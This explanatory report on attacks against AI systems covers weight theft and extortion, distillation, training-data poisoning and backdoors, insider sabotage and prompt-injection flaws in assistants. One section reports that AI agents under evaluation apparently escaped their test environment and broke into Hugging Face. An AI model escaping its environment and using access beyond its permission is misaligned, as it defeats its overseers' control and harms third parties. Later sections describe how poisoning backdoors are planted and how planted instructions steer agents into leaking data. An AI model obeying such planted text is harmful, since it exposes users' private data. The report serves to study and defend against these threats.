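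Evans had monitored the other decoys for many months and seen nothing similar on them, before or since. That is at least as informative as the visit. A few decoys can't represent the whole internet, but these give little support to the idea that criminals in 2024 were searching it for platforms that manage models, even though they were already hijacking hundreds of Ray clusters.

### The Hugging Face breach

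In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through flaws in the software that processes datasets. The intruder reached internal data and cloud credentials, though the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out many thousands of actions, and it couldn't tell which model the system used.

Aviatrix (2026), a company that sells cloud network security, wrote that the breach and the newly reported ENCFORGE ransomware "confirmed that AI infrastructure is now a primary attack target". It also warned that attackers now had an AI system capable of large, complex break-ins. Two days later it added a correction, because OpenAI had disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that the models had likely broken out of the test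 environment and attacked Hugging Face to get information about the test.

Hugging Face had to deal with the breach as it would any other. But nobody was trying to make money from it and no criminal had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so it is not evidence of what criminals want. It is debatable whether the breach counts as a recorded incident, because no person is known to have intended the harm.

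Aviatrix maintained that its advice was unchanged, and it had a point about defence, because restricting the outside machines that a server can contact is useful against both criminals and runaway tests. But it had lost half the evidence for its claim that AI infrastructure was a primary target. Even two criminal attacks could not have shown this, since that would require a comparison with attacks on everything else.

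The mistake is easy to make because the methods looked professional. The agents worked from many short-lived machines and moved their control points between public services, as a capable gang might. Mining campaigns are easier to interpret. Investigators who find a mining program can often see the account it pays its earnings into. This is direct evidence of a financial motive, even if they never learn the owner's name.

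### Computing power, credentials or the model

Records up to mid-2026 suggest that most of these criminals wanted computing power and passwords. The ShadowRay gangs ran the same kind of miner whether a cluster was training a medical model or sitting idle. They left in place models that they could have deleted or encrypted. In 2025 they also limited their use of the machines so that the owner wouldn't investigate, whereas a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to demand payment.

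Ordinary thieves also now seem to collect keys for AI services. Aviatrix describes PCPJack, a self-spreading program that gathers 30 kinds of credentials, including those for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and common server software.

People who buy stolen access, however, are paying to use a powerful model, even if the victim's own weights are incidental to them. Storm-2139's customers wanted pictures that only an image model could make for them, but they didn't need the victim's own model. Similarly, a reseller who broke into the boiler company would be glad to find its paid account with a large provider and would have little use for a model specialized in pumps.

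Mining is also easier to detect than model theft. A miner runs for weeks, slows the machines down and leaves a trail of payments. Copying the boiler company's 16-gigabyte weights file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two minutes, and might go unnoticed on a server that moves large files all day. Investigators would therefore find many more miners than model thieves even if both were common. The reports establish that mining was widespread, but model theft may not have been rare.

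None of these campaigns involved a ransom demand for a model, and extortion would have been harder to miss. But according to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine a LiteLLM flaw with another to take over a server without a password. Wiz doesn't say what the group did once inside. JADEPUFFER, the operator behind ENCFORGE, got in through a similar flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, which failed to check who was sending it code.

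## Stolen models and threats to publish them, from 2023

An intruder who gains access to a company's model can copy it and demand money to keep the copy secret. Someone who can't break in may still be able to imitate the model using only its answers, a method called extraction.

### Copying the weights

Stealing weights is an ordinary file transfer. Engineers measure connections in bits and files in bytes, and a byte is eight bits, so copying S gigabytes at R gigabits per second takes

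t = 8S / R seconds

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes.

The owner can slow a thief by limiting how fast the server sends data to outside machines. A limit of 10 megabits per second would make the same transfer take 31 hours and still let the server send about 600 answers of 2,000 characters every second. But the limit protects only that server. A thief with the password to the company's cloud storage can download the copy kept there at full speed.

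The best-known leak of model weights followed Meta's announcement in February 2023 of LLaMA, a family of four language models. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, but about a week after the announcement somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. No break-in is known to have been involved. The four models had about 117 billion weights in total, or about 235 gigabytes. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those already on people's computers.

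Nobody is known to have demanded money from Meta, and such a demand might not have worked. In July 2023 the company released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and most businesses to use. The leak still shows that a developer permanently loses control of a model once its weights are public.

Insiders can also take a model, or the knowledge needed to build one. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers. According to prosecutors, he pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. An alarm for 140-gigabyte transfers would have missed such small files.

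In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential material about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. A civil complaint is weaker evidence than a conviction. Neither case has publicly established that an insider stole a finished model's weights, and neither involved a ransom.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction can recover the exact weights of a very simple model, such as the linear classifier in the panda example, which has one weight for each of 10,000 pixels. If an outsider submits a picture whose first pixel is 1 and whose other pixels are all 0, the score equals the first weight. Ten thousand such pictures, one for each pixel, reveal the whole model if the service returns exact scores.

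A large language model has many layers, so a single answer doesn't isolate any one weight. The copier instead trains a second model, known as the student, on the original's answers. This method, called distillation, lowers the loss

L = −ln q(y | x)

where x is the question, y is the original model's answer and q is the probability that the student gives to that answer. If the student starts with a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is 0.22. In practice the software calculates this for each token of the answer in turn.

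The student model has its own weights, possibly far fewer than the original, and it learns mainly what the copier asked about. A rival that asked the boiler company's assistant 20,000 questions about error codes might get a model that answers such questions well but repeats the original's mistakes. The rival would not get the company's checkpoints or repair tickets, or a model that is good at answering questions about refunds.

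The largest public accusation of this kind came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

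If the average answer was 500 tokens long, the three companies collected about 8 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $120,000. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, 175 times as many, so this many answers are better suited to improving an existing model than to training one from scratch.

Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service, so its figure is credible. Identifying who was behind the accounts is harder, and Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused. When TechInformed reported the allegations, none of the three had responded publicly or to requests for comment. All three had models in the top 15 of a performance ranking, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of that performance came from Claude.

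The dispute is also about permission. Anthropic accuses the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) also discusses the line between this conduct and standard industry practice.

Extraction is much less useful to an extortionist than to a competitor. It produces an imperfect imitation of the model, and the owner has less to fear from the publication of an imitation than of the exact weights.

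### The Novo Nordisk claims

In June 2026 two groups of hackers separately claimed to have stolen AI models from Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. One was FulcrumSec, which steals data and threatens to publish it, and which had appeared the previous autumn. The other used the name TheUSERS007.

| | FulcrumSec | TheUSERS007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom demanded | $25 million | $50 million |
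| AI material claimed | 33 trained models and 75 datasets | 16.7 gigabytes of trained weights, 113 training configurations and a 500-megabyte dataset |
| Claimed period of access | More than two months | 5 to 7 June |
| Material published | 264 gigabytes in June, and later a further release of about 1.05 terabytes, by the group's own account | None reported |
| Company's response | Confirmed a break-in and the copying of data | Had not confirmed the attack |

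Reportedly, neither group was paid. Information Age reports that 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes FulcrumSec claimed to have taken were models and datasets from Novo Nordisk's Hugging Face accounts. FulcrumSec said the company's security team had detected the group in other systems but had not noticed it on Hugging Face until it made contact.

According to The HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack*, FulcrumSec said it got in with credentials that two teams had left in the public code of their websites. One credential opened hundreds of code repositories, which contained more passwords. If this is true, careless handling of keys exposed the models, just as it has let other intruders into AI servers.

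Novo Nordisk (2026) confirmed much less. In a statement on 11 June, it said that somebody had accessed a limited number of its internal systems and copied "certain non-public data, including personal data". The statement does not mention AI models. After the first release, a spokesperson told Information Age that the company was aware of claims that copied data had appeared online.

FulcrumSec released three models as samples that outsiders could examine: one for chemical language, one for images of cells and one that it said Novo Nordisk had built for its own internal data. The 264 gigabytes published in June left out most of the AI material. Paubox, relaying a report by GovInfoSecurity, describes a later release that the group said contained 30 models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images. The 30 models would be the original 33 minus the three samples, but reports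 differ on the number of datasets.

A terabyte of specialised research files would be difficult to fake, so FulcrumSec's claim is plausible. But none of these reports includes an independent test of the models or a statement from the company that they are genuine. The reports therefore establish that data was stolen from Novo Nordisk and that files the thieves called its models were published, but not that the thieves had working copies of its most valuable models.

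Some details of FulcrumSec's account are also uncertain. The group said that Novo Nordisk negotiated for several weeks before going silent on 11 June, but *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) dates the start of the talks to 1 June, only ten days earlier.

The evidence for the second theft is weaker. Proffitt (2026), in *Novo Nordisk Clinical Trial Data Targeted in Data Attack*, attributes the claim about 16.7 gigabytes of weights to TheUSERS007, while Paganini attributes it to FulcrumSec. Proffitt's version is more convincing because it follows what TheUSERS007 told the website DataBreaches.net. FulcrumSec suggested that its rival's claim might be real, but extortion gangs are not reliable sources.

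Even if somebody did take the 16.7 gigabytes, the size is a poor guide to their value. A file that big could contain an original model that took years of research or a public model with minor changes. The boiler company's file is about the same size, and it is based on a model that anyone can download.

In *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026), Behnaz Karimi, who helped to develop a free questionnaire for assessing the risk of ransomware to AI systems, cites the alleged theft from Novo Nordisk as a sign that such attacks are slowly starting to happen. The case counts as ransomware only if the term includes theft without encryption. Paubox quotes a description of FulcrumSec as a group that uses no ransomware encryptors, and Novo Nordisk said that its core operations kept running. The company took some systems offline itself as a precaution.

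### What a threat to publish is worth

Backups can't stop a leak, and the owner can't disable a stolen model the way a company can cancel a stolen password.

Suppose that publication would cost the owner an amount L. The chance of publication is p₀ if the owner refuses to pay and p₁ if the owner pays. Paying a ransom R makes financial sense only if

R < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If paying would lower the chance of publication from 90% to 40%, a $25 million ransom would be worthwhile only if publication would cost more than $50 million. If the owner thinks publication is equally likely either way, no ransom is worth paying. The result depends heavily on p₁, the chance of publication after payment, which the owner can't check. A victim who pays for decryption can test whether the key works, but a thief can't prove that no copy of a stolen file remains. TNW's *Hacking group claims it breached Novo Nordisk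 and demanded $25m* makes the same objection to paying and adds that the money funds the next attack.

FulcrumSec's conduct affects p₀ for its future victims. The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026) reported that the group was considering selling parts of the data after the company refused to pay. The group later said that Chinese buyers had shown interest but that it preferred to publish the models for everyone. Publishing means giving up both the ransom and any sale, since buyers could get the models for free, but it gives the next company that receives a demand from FulcrumSec more reason to believe the threat.

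The loss L depends on the model, and could be very large for a proprietary drug-discovery model, because a competitor might learn which compounds to test without paying for the research. Lawfare reports that FulcrumSec used a team of AI agents to analyse the stolen models and believed that the data could save competitors three to five years of development. Matt Kimpel, a security executive whom Proffitt interviewed, said that stolen research stays valuable for a long time and has many possible buyers, while a bank can cancel a stolen payment card in a day.

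FulcrumSec had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and its account isn't consistent. It later spoke of a laboratory skipping a decade of research "for a few million dollars". If that was all a buyer would pay, the data's market value was far below the $25 million demand, although the harm to Novo Nordisk could exceed any one buyer's gain. The hackers also admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads".

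A competitor would need to know how to prepare data for the models and how far to trust their predictions. It might also have to hide the models' origin from its own lawyers and business partners. The datasets could be worth more than the weights, because a competitor could train its own newer models on half a terabyte of cell images.

The boiler company's assistant is a much poorer target. Anyone can already download its base model, and the fine-tuning added knowledge of pumps and error codes that a rival could get from its own repair records. If publishing the weights would cost the company $5,000, even a perfectly reliable promise to keep them secret would be worth at most $5,000.

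That estimate changes if the model has memorised customers' details. Language models can repeat passages from their training data, and in 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered more than 600 such passages from the public model GPT-2, some containing names and contact details. If the assistant had memorised addresses and complaints from the repair tickets, anyone with its weights could try to extract them as many times as they liked.

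The customers would then suffer most of the harm. The company might face lawsuits and fines, and paying the thief would not remove any legal duty to report the theft. But a thief who also had the tickets could publish those instead, since they are complete and easier to read than anything the model might repeat. Memorised data adds most to the thief's leverage when the company has deleted the original records but kept the model it trained on them.

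## Poisoned training data and sabotaged training

An attacker can change what a model learns by poisoning its training data or interfering with the training run.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weak example of poisoning, though it may be why poisoning was the most feared attack in Microsoft's 2020 interviews. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two other services on 23 March 2016 and took it offline that evening, after it praised Hitler and endorsed a conspiracy theory. The usual explanation is that its users had taught it to be racist.

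On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, traced the worst posts to a simpler cause: users could make Tay post any text with the command "repeat after me". Users of the forum 4chan had been provoking Tay for almost six hours, with little effect, when one of them discovered the command. Another soon posted instructions, and people dictated whatever they wanted Tay to say. Thomas first thought that Tay had also learned the dictated phrases and reused them, but he withdrew this claim when he found no evidence for it. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* relays his conclusion that the command came from ALICE, an older rule-based chatbot.

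A chatbot that repeats dictated words hasn't necessarily learned anything. However, Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and at least one offensive reply came without the command. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability" but did not explain the vulnerability, as The Next Web (2016) noted.

Thomas also quotes an anonymous developer whose chatbot became racist within about two days of going live. The developer's logs showed that the chatbot had learned the racism from one hostile user, and it still made occasional racist remarks months later. Nobody can check the story, but it describes a clearer case of poisoning than Tay, because the effect lasted after the user's messages stopped.

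### How altered examples enter a training set

A large language model learns first from a huge amount of public text, in a stage called pretraining, and then from smaller collections that teach it to answer questions or use tools. An attacker can poison pretraining by putting text on a web page and waiting for a crawler, a program that copies web pages, to collect it. Developers filter the copied pages and train on what remains, so a poisoned page that gets through the filters affects the weights in the same way as any other page.

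Deleting the page after training does not change the model, and a page posted after the crawl cannot affect it. The attacker therefore has to guess what the developer will collect. In its account of the 2025 experiment described below, Anthropic sees this as an advantage for defenders, who can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

Attackers can poison training data without owning a website, by posting comments on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines this method and suggests that developers strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive copies of a page to find new additions. The boiler company has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its customers write part of each repair ticket, so somebody could send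 in false complaints before the next round of fine-tuning.

If many tickets gave the wrong meaning for an error code, the assistant would answer badly and the engineers would probably notice. Ulasen had this kind of poisoning in mind when he recommended checking accuracy every day. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. If the normal accuracy is A, a share q of the test questions contains the trigger, and the trigger always causes a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is

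A′ = (1 − q) × A

If a model's normal accuracy is 95% and the trigger appears in one question out of 10,000, the measured accuracy is 94.99%. A test of 1,000 questions would probably not include the trigger.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities reported the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write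 gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

The researchers tested the models on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what they wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and qᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough for any model.

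Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The researchers trained larger models on more text, at about 20 tokens per weight, so a fixed percentage would have required far more poisoned documents for the larger models. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these numbers:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Documents that were enough |
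|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 154,800 | 250 |

An experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data is enough doesn't settle whether a large developer is at much risk, since hardly anyone could place 155,000 documents in its data. If 250 documents are enough at every model size, the attack doesn't get harder as the training data grows. It may get easier, because a developer that collects more pages gives an attacker more places to plant the documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

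Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean documents do little to teach the model a different response to it. The poisoned share may matter more when the attacker wants to lower the model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites recent work that adds the poisoned fraction to the formulas researchers use to predict a model's performance.

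The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two further tests. In one, the researchers resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The fine-tuning result matters more to the boiler company than the pretraining result, because the company fine-tunes a model but doesn't pretrain one.

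These were laboratory demonstrations, and a model that writes gibberish does little harm. Souly and colleagues say they did not show a complete attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not test models with more than 13 billion weights. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty was getting their text into the training data at all, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

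### Whether a backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this missing step with a more harmful backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned the models into AI agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, an agent could issue a command the attacker had chosen.

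The attack worked on 92.7% of the test prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. It worked on 10.5% in the largest model when the trigger was an unusual one that an attacker would have to plant. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful command. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure.

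The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. After pretraining, the largest averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart. A company that buys or downloads a model therefore can't rule out a backdoor by checking that the model performs well on such tests.

However, 0.1% of this training data was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the unusual trigger still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts. They ran that test on only one model. The backdoor was much less reliable than the one in the 2025 experiment, despite using ten times as many documents, so 250 shouldn't be assumed to be enough for every kind of attack. Two of the researchers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the earlier study, so the new one isn't a fully independent check.

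### The dismissed intern at ByteDance

An insider can damage a model without getting anything past a crawler or a filter. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models. The intern belonged to the advertising technology team, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

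it-daily's *ByteDance fires intern for AI sabotage* reports rumours on Chinese social media which claimed that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated its computing resources and had disrupted training on more than 8,000 graphics processors. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* reports that ByteDance called the number inaccurate. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, puts the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance said that online reports of the damage were exaggerated.

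Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* says the intern allegedly gained unauthorised access to the company's language-model systems. It also cites a report by the news outlet Jiemian that engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If Jiemian was right, a saboteur could do damage for some time while colleagues looked for an ordinary fault.

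ByteDance had little reason to invent an embarrassing case of sabotage, so its confirmation is good evidence that an insider deliberately disrupted its training. Its claim that the damage was limited is weaker evidence, because the company had an obvious interest in saying so. In its statement, ByteDance didn't say whether the intern altered data, code or checkpoints, so the case can't confidently be counted as poisoning. None of these reports mentions a ransom demand.

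### Text planted for models to learn

Some people openly plant bad data to protest against companies that collect their work. The program Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of worthless pages, and Poison Fountain supplies them with defective code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, an organisation whose web archive many developers use for training, captured 53 pages from one Nepenthes maze in 2025. One of those pages reached FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl's archives.

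That is about what the filters would be expected to let through. The researchers' reproduction of FineWeb's filtering kept 3.0% of the maze pages. A reproduction of the training-data filter for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, even though an audit found defects in 66.5% of the code it examined. At these rates, getting 250 items past the filters would take about 8,300 captured maze pages or 267 pieces of Poison Fountain code.

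The 2025 experiment isn't comparable beyond that, because 250 unrelated pieces of bad code don't share a trigger. *Anti-AI in the Wild* shows that such material reaches training data, but the one maze page in FineWeb isn't evidence that any model became worse.

There is more evidence that Pravda, a Russian network of propaganda websites, has affected chatbots' answers. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025), analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in spring 2025 that the network was influencing popular chatbots. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a false article without having trained on it. A chatbot that does this will stop when the article disappears from its search results. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to show whether the influence came from training or from search, but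 *Data poisoning* does not report such a test.

### The claim that ransomware groups use poisoning

Behnaz Karimi, the main developer of the RAID-AI framework, gave Poireault two examples in October 2026. One was the Novo Nordisk case. The other was a blog post of 21 April 2025 by Zoran Mitrovic, an engineering manager at Kintra Health. According to Poireault, the post detailed how ransomware actors had used data poisoning.

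Poireault's account of the post mentions no victim, ransomware group, poisoned model or ransom demand. Without at least a victim or an investigator's findings, the claim does not count as a recorded incident. The post itself may describe a real case, but its author isn't reported to have investigated one, so it is weak evidence that criminals already work this way.

The idea was circulating at the time as a prediction. Cybersecurity News' *Data Poisoning*, an article from the same month, calls poisoning the next evolution of ransomware and gives hypothetical examples in which criminals secretly change a company's accounts or patients' medical histories. Such changes to business records would do harm even at a company with no AI. Six months later, in Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025), the security specialist Tony Anscombe was still predicting that ransomware gangs would poison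 companies' internal models. His forecast doesn't support Karimi's claim, but it doesn't disprove it either, because he added that such poisoning would be "really hard to detect".

One documented case connects ransomware with poisoning. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes many altered copies of one ransomware program on VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share suspicious files. Somebody had generated the copies with a tool, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Some of them no longer ran but were still labelled as the same ransomware. A detector trained on such files could learn to treat harmless, broken programs as ransomware. The ransomware files were the poisoned data, and AVID does not mention anyone demanding money to remove them.

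### What a ransom for removing poison would involve

Suppose a criminal sent the boiler company false tickets, waited for the next round of fine-tuning and then demanded money to undo the damage. The criminal would first have to prove that the model had a backdoor. A ransomware gang can prove that it has the key by decrypting one file, which doesn't help the victim recover the others. Demonstrating a backdoor's trigger would help the victim much more, because the company's engineers could search the tickets for the trigger and remove the false ones.

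A criminal who keeps the trigger secret can only claim that the model was poisoned, and anyone could say the same about a clean model. The company would struggle to disprove it. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, and testing a thousand a second would take about 250,000 years. Close guesses wouldn't help much, since the models in the 2025 study mostly behaved normally when they saw a phrase similar to the trigger. The engineers would do better to search the tickets for odd, recurring phrases, though they might miss a trigger made of ordinary words.

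Paying the criminal would also help the company less than it does after an encryption attack. A decryption key restores the files exactly, but no key can remove the poison from a trained model, because training has spread the effects of true and false tickets across the same weights. The criminal could offer only a list of the false tickets, and the company would then have to return to its base model or an earlier checkpoint and fine-tune again without them.

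It would have to do that even if it refused to pay. Let F be the cost of finding the false tickets without help and C the cost of retraining. Refusing costs F + C. Paying a ransom R costs R + C if the list is complete, and another F if it isn't and the company has to search anyway. If the list has a probability q of being complete, paying makes sense only if

R < q × F

The company has to retrain the model whether or not it buys the list, so the cost of retraining doesn't affect how much it should pay. If a search would take $10,000 of the engineers' time and the company thinks the list has an even chance of being complete, it should pay no more than $5,000. Even this limit assumes that the company would eventually discover a missing entry, which it might not, because a retrained model with a second backdoor could still pass every ordinary test.

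The developer of a large model would have more to lose. Searching billions of web pages for poisoned data costs far more than searching repair tickets, and a criminal could threaten to publish the trigger while people were still using the model. But this is closer to a threat to publish stolen weights, because paying would only keep the trigger secret and would not remove the backdoor. The threat could also weaken before the criminal made it, because further clean training might weaken the backdoor or the developer might replace the model with one trained on different data.

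## Instructions planted for chatbots and agents, from 2023

Prompt injection works on a finished model as soon as the model reads the attacker's text, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains on it. The injection leaves the weights unchanged, and the attacker usually wants something else that the AI system can reach, such as customers' addresses or a company's files.

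### One stream of text

Suppose the boiler company's office manager asks an email assistant to summarise the new messages. The model receives the company's standing instructions, the manager's request and the text of the emails, in that order, as a single sequence of tokens. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart by fixed rules, but a language model has only the tendencies it learned in training to tell them apart, and a sentence in an email can look just like a request from the manager. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives this difficulty in separating commands from data as a key cause of the weakness.

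A customer writes about a dripping valve and ends with a line asking any AI assistant to describe her as the company's favourite customer. If the model treats that line as an instruction, the only result is a silly summary for the manager.

If the assistant can also search the whole mailbox, an attacker could plant an instruction to include other customers' addresses in the summary. This would be a nuisance but not a leak, because only the manager sees the summary. The same mistake by the model could leak the addresses if the assistant can also send email or do anything else whose result an outsider can see.

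An assistant can leak data through planted instructions only if it receives text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send data out. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) calls this kind of flaw the "lethal trifecta".

### From chatbots to agents

In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues named this method indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model directly. They showed that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also built test applications in which planted instructions could spread by email.

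People can also inject instructions directly by typing them. In *Beware the poisoned prompt*, Collard recalls a car dealership's chatbot that somebody manipulated into agreeing to sell a luxury vehicle for $1. The chatbot could only write text, and there is no sign that the dealer handed over a car. An agent connected to the dealer's ordering system could have done more damage by making the same mistake.

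By 2025 companies had connected their assistants to mail, calendars, files and customer records, and researchers kept finding ways to get data out of them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let instructions hidden in an email make the assistant send out sensitive documents without the user clicking anything. ShareLeak affected agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which could read text that an outsider entered in a form.

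| Flaw | Product | Found by | Data at risk | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Documents | By June 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | Noma Security | Email addresses of potential customers | September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | Radware | Connected mail and files | Mid-December 2025 |
| ShareLeak | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Capsule Security | Company data the agent could reach | 15 January 2026 |
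| Calendar flaw | Google Gemini | Miggo Security | Details of private meetings | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Varonis | Mail and stored files | June 2026 |

Security researchers found all six, and no public report describes a criminal using any of them. For ShareLeak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) records an official fix and the status "Not Exploited". Claw Times claims the fix did not fully stop data from leaking, but this is unconfirmed. The other reports, including The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) and TechRadar's article on SearchLeak, describe what an attacker could have taken.

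Such findings can be mistaken for thefts. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes flaws that Capsule discovered, although its heading suggests that customers of Microsoft and Salesforce lost data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test in which Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent made by the consultancy McKinsey and used one email to get it to reveal customer data.

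However, a real theft might leave the victim little evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that ShadowLeak, an earlier flaw in ChatGPT, sent data out directly from OpenAI's cloud, where a customer's security software could not detect it.

### Planted instructions on live websites

Website owners and others have been planting large numbers of instructions for AI systems on web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They rejected more than half of the matches, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

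Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The researchers sorted them by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Changing the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
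| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were requests for nonsense, and the most common wording in the collection was a request for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive instructions as offensive. But site operators had placed about four-fifths of the instructions found in Common Crawl, and the usual targets were programs that collect web pages. Many of the people who planted them were probably trying to protect their own websites or amuse themselves. A more worrying group of 157 contained destructive commands, such as orders to delete a database.

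About one instruction in ten was promotional, and about one in five tested whether the visitor was an AI. The study has no separate count of pranks. Thirteen instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to make the system reveal information it was supposed to keep private, and nine of those were aimed only at the system's own hidden instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 planted instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and checked the answers by hand. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and 0.2% when they supplied the raw response from the web server.

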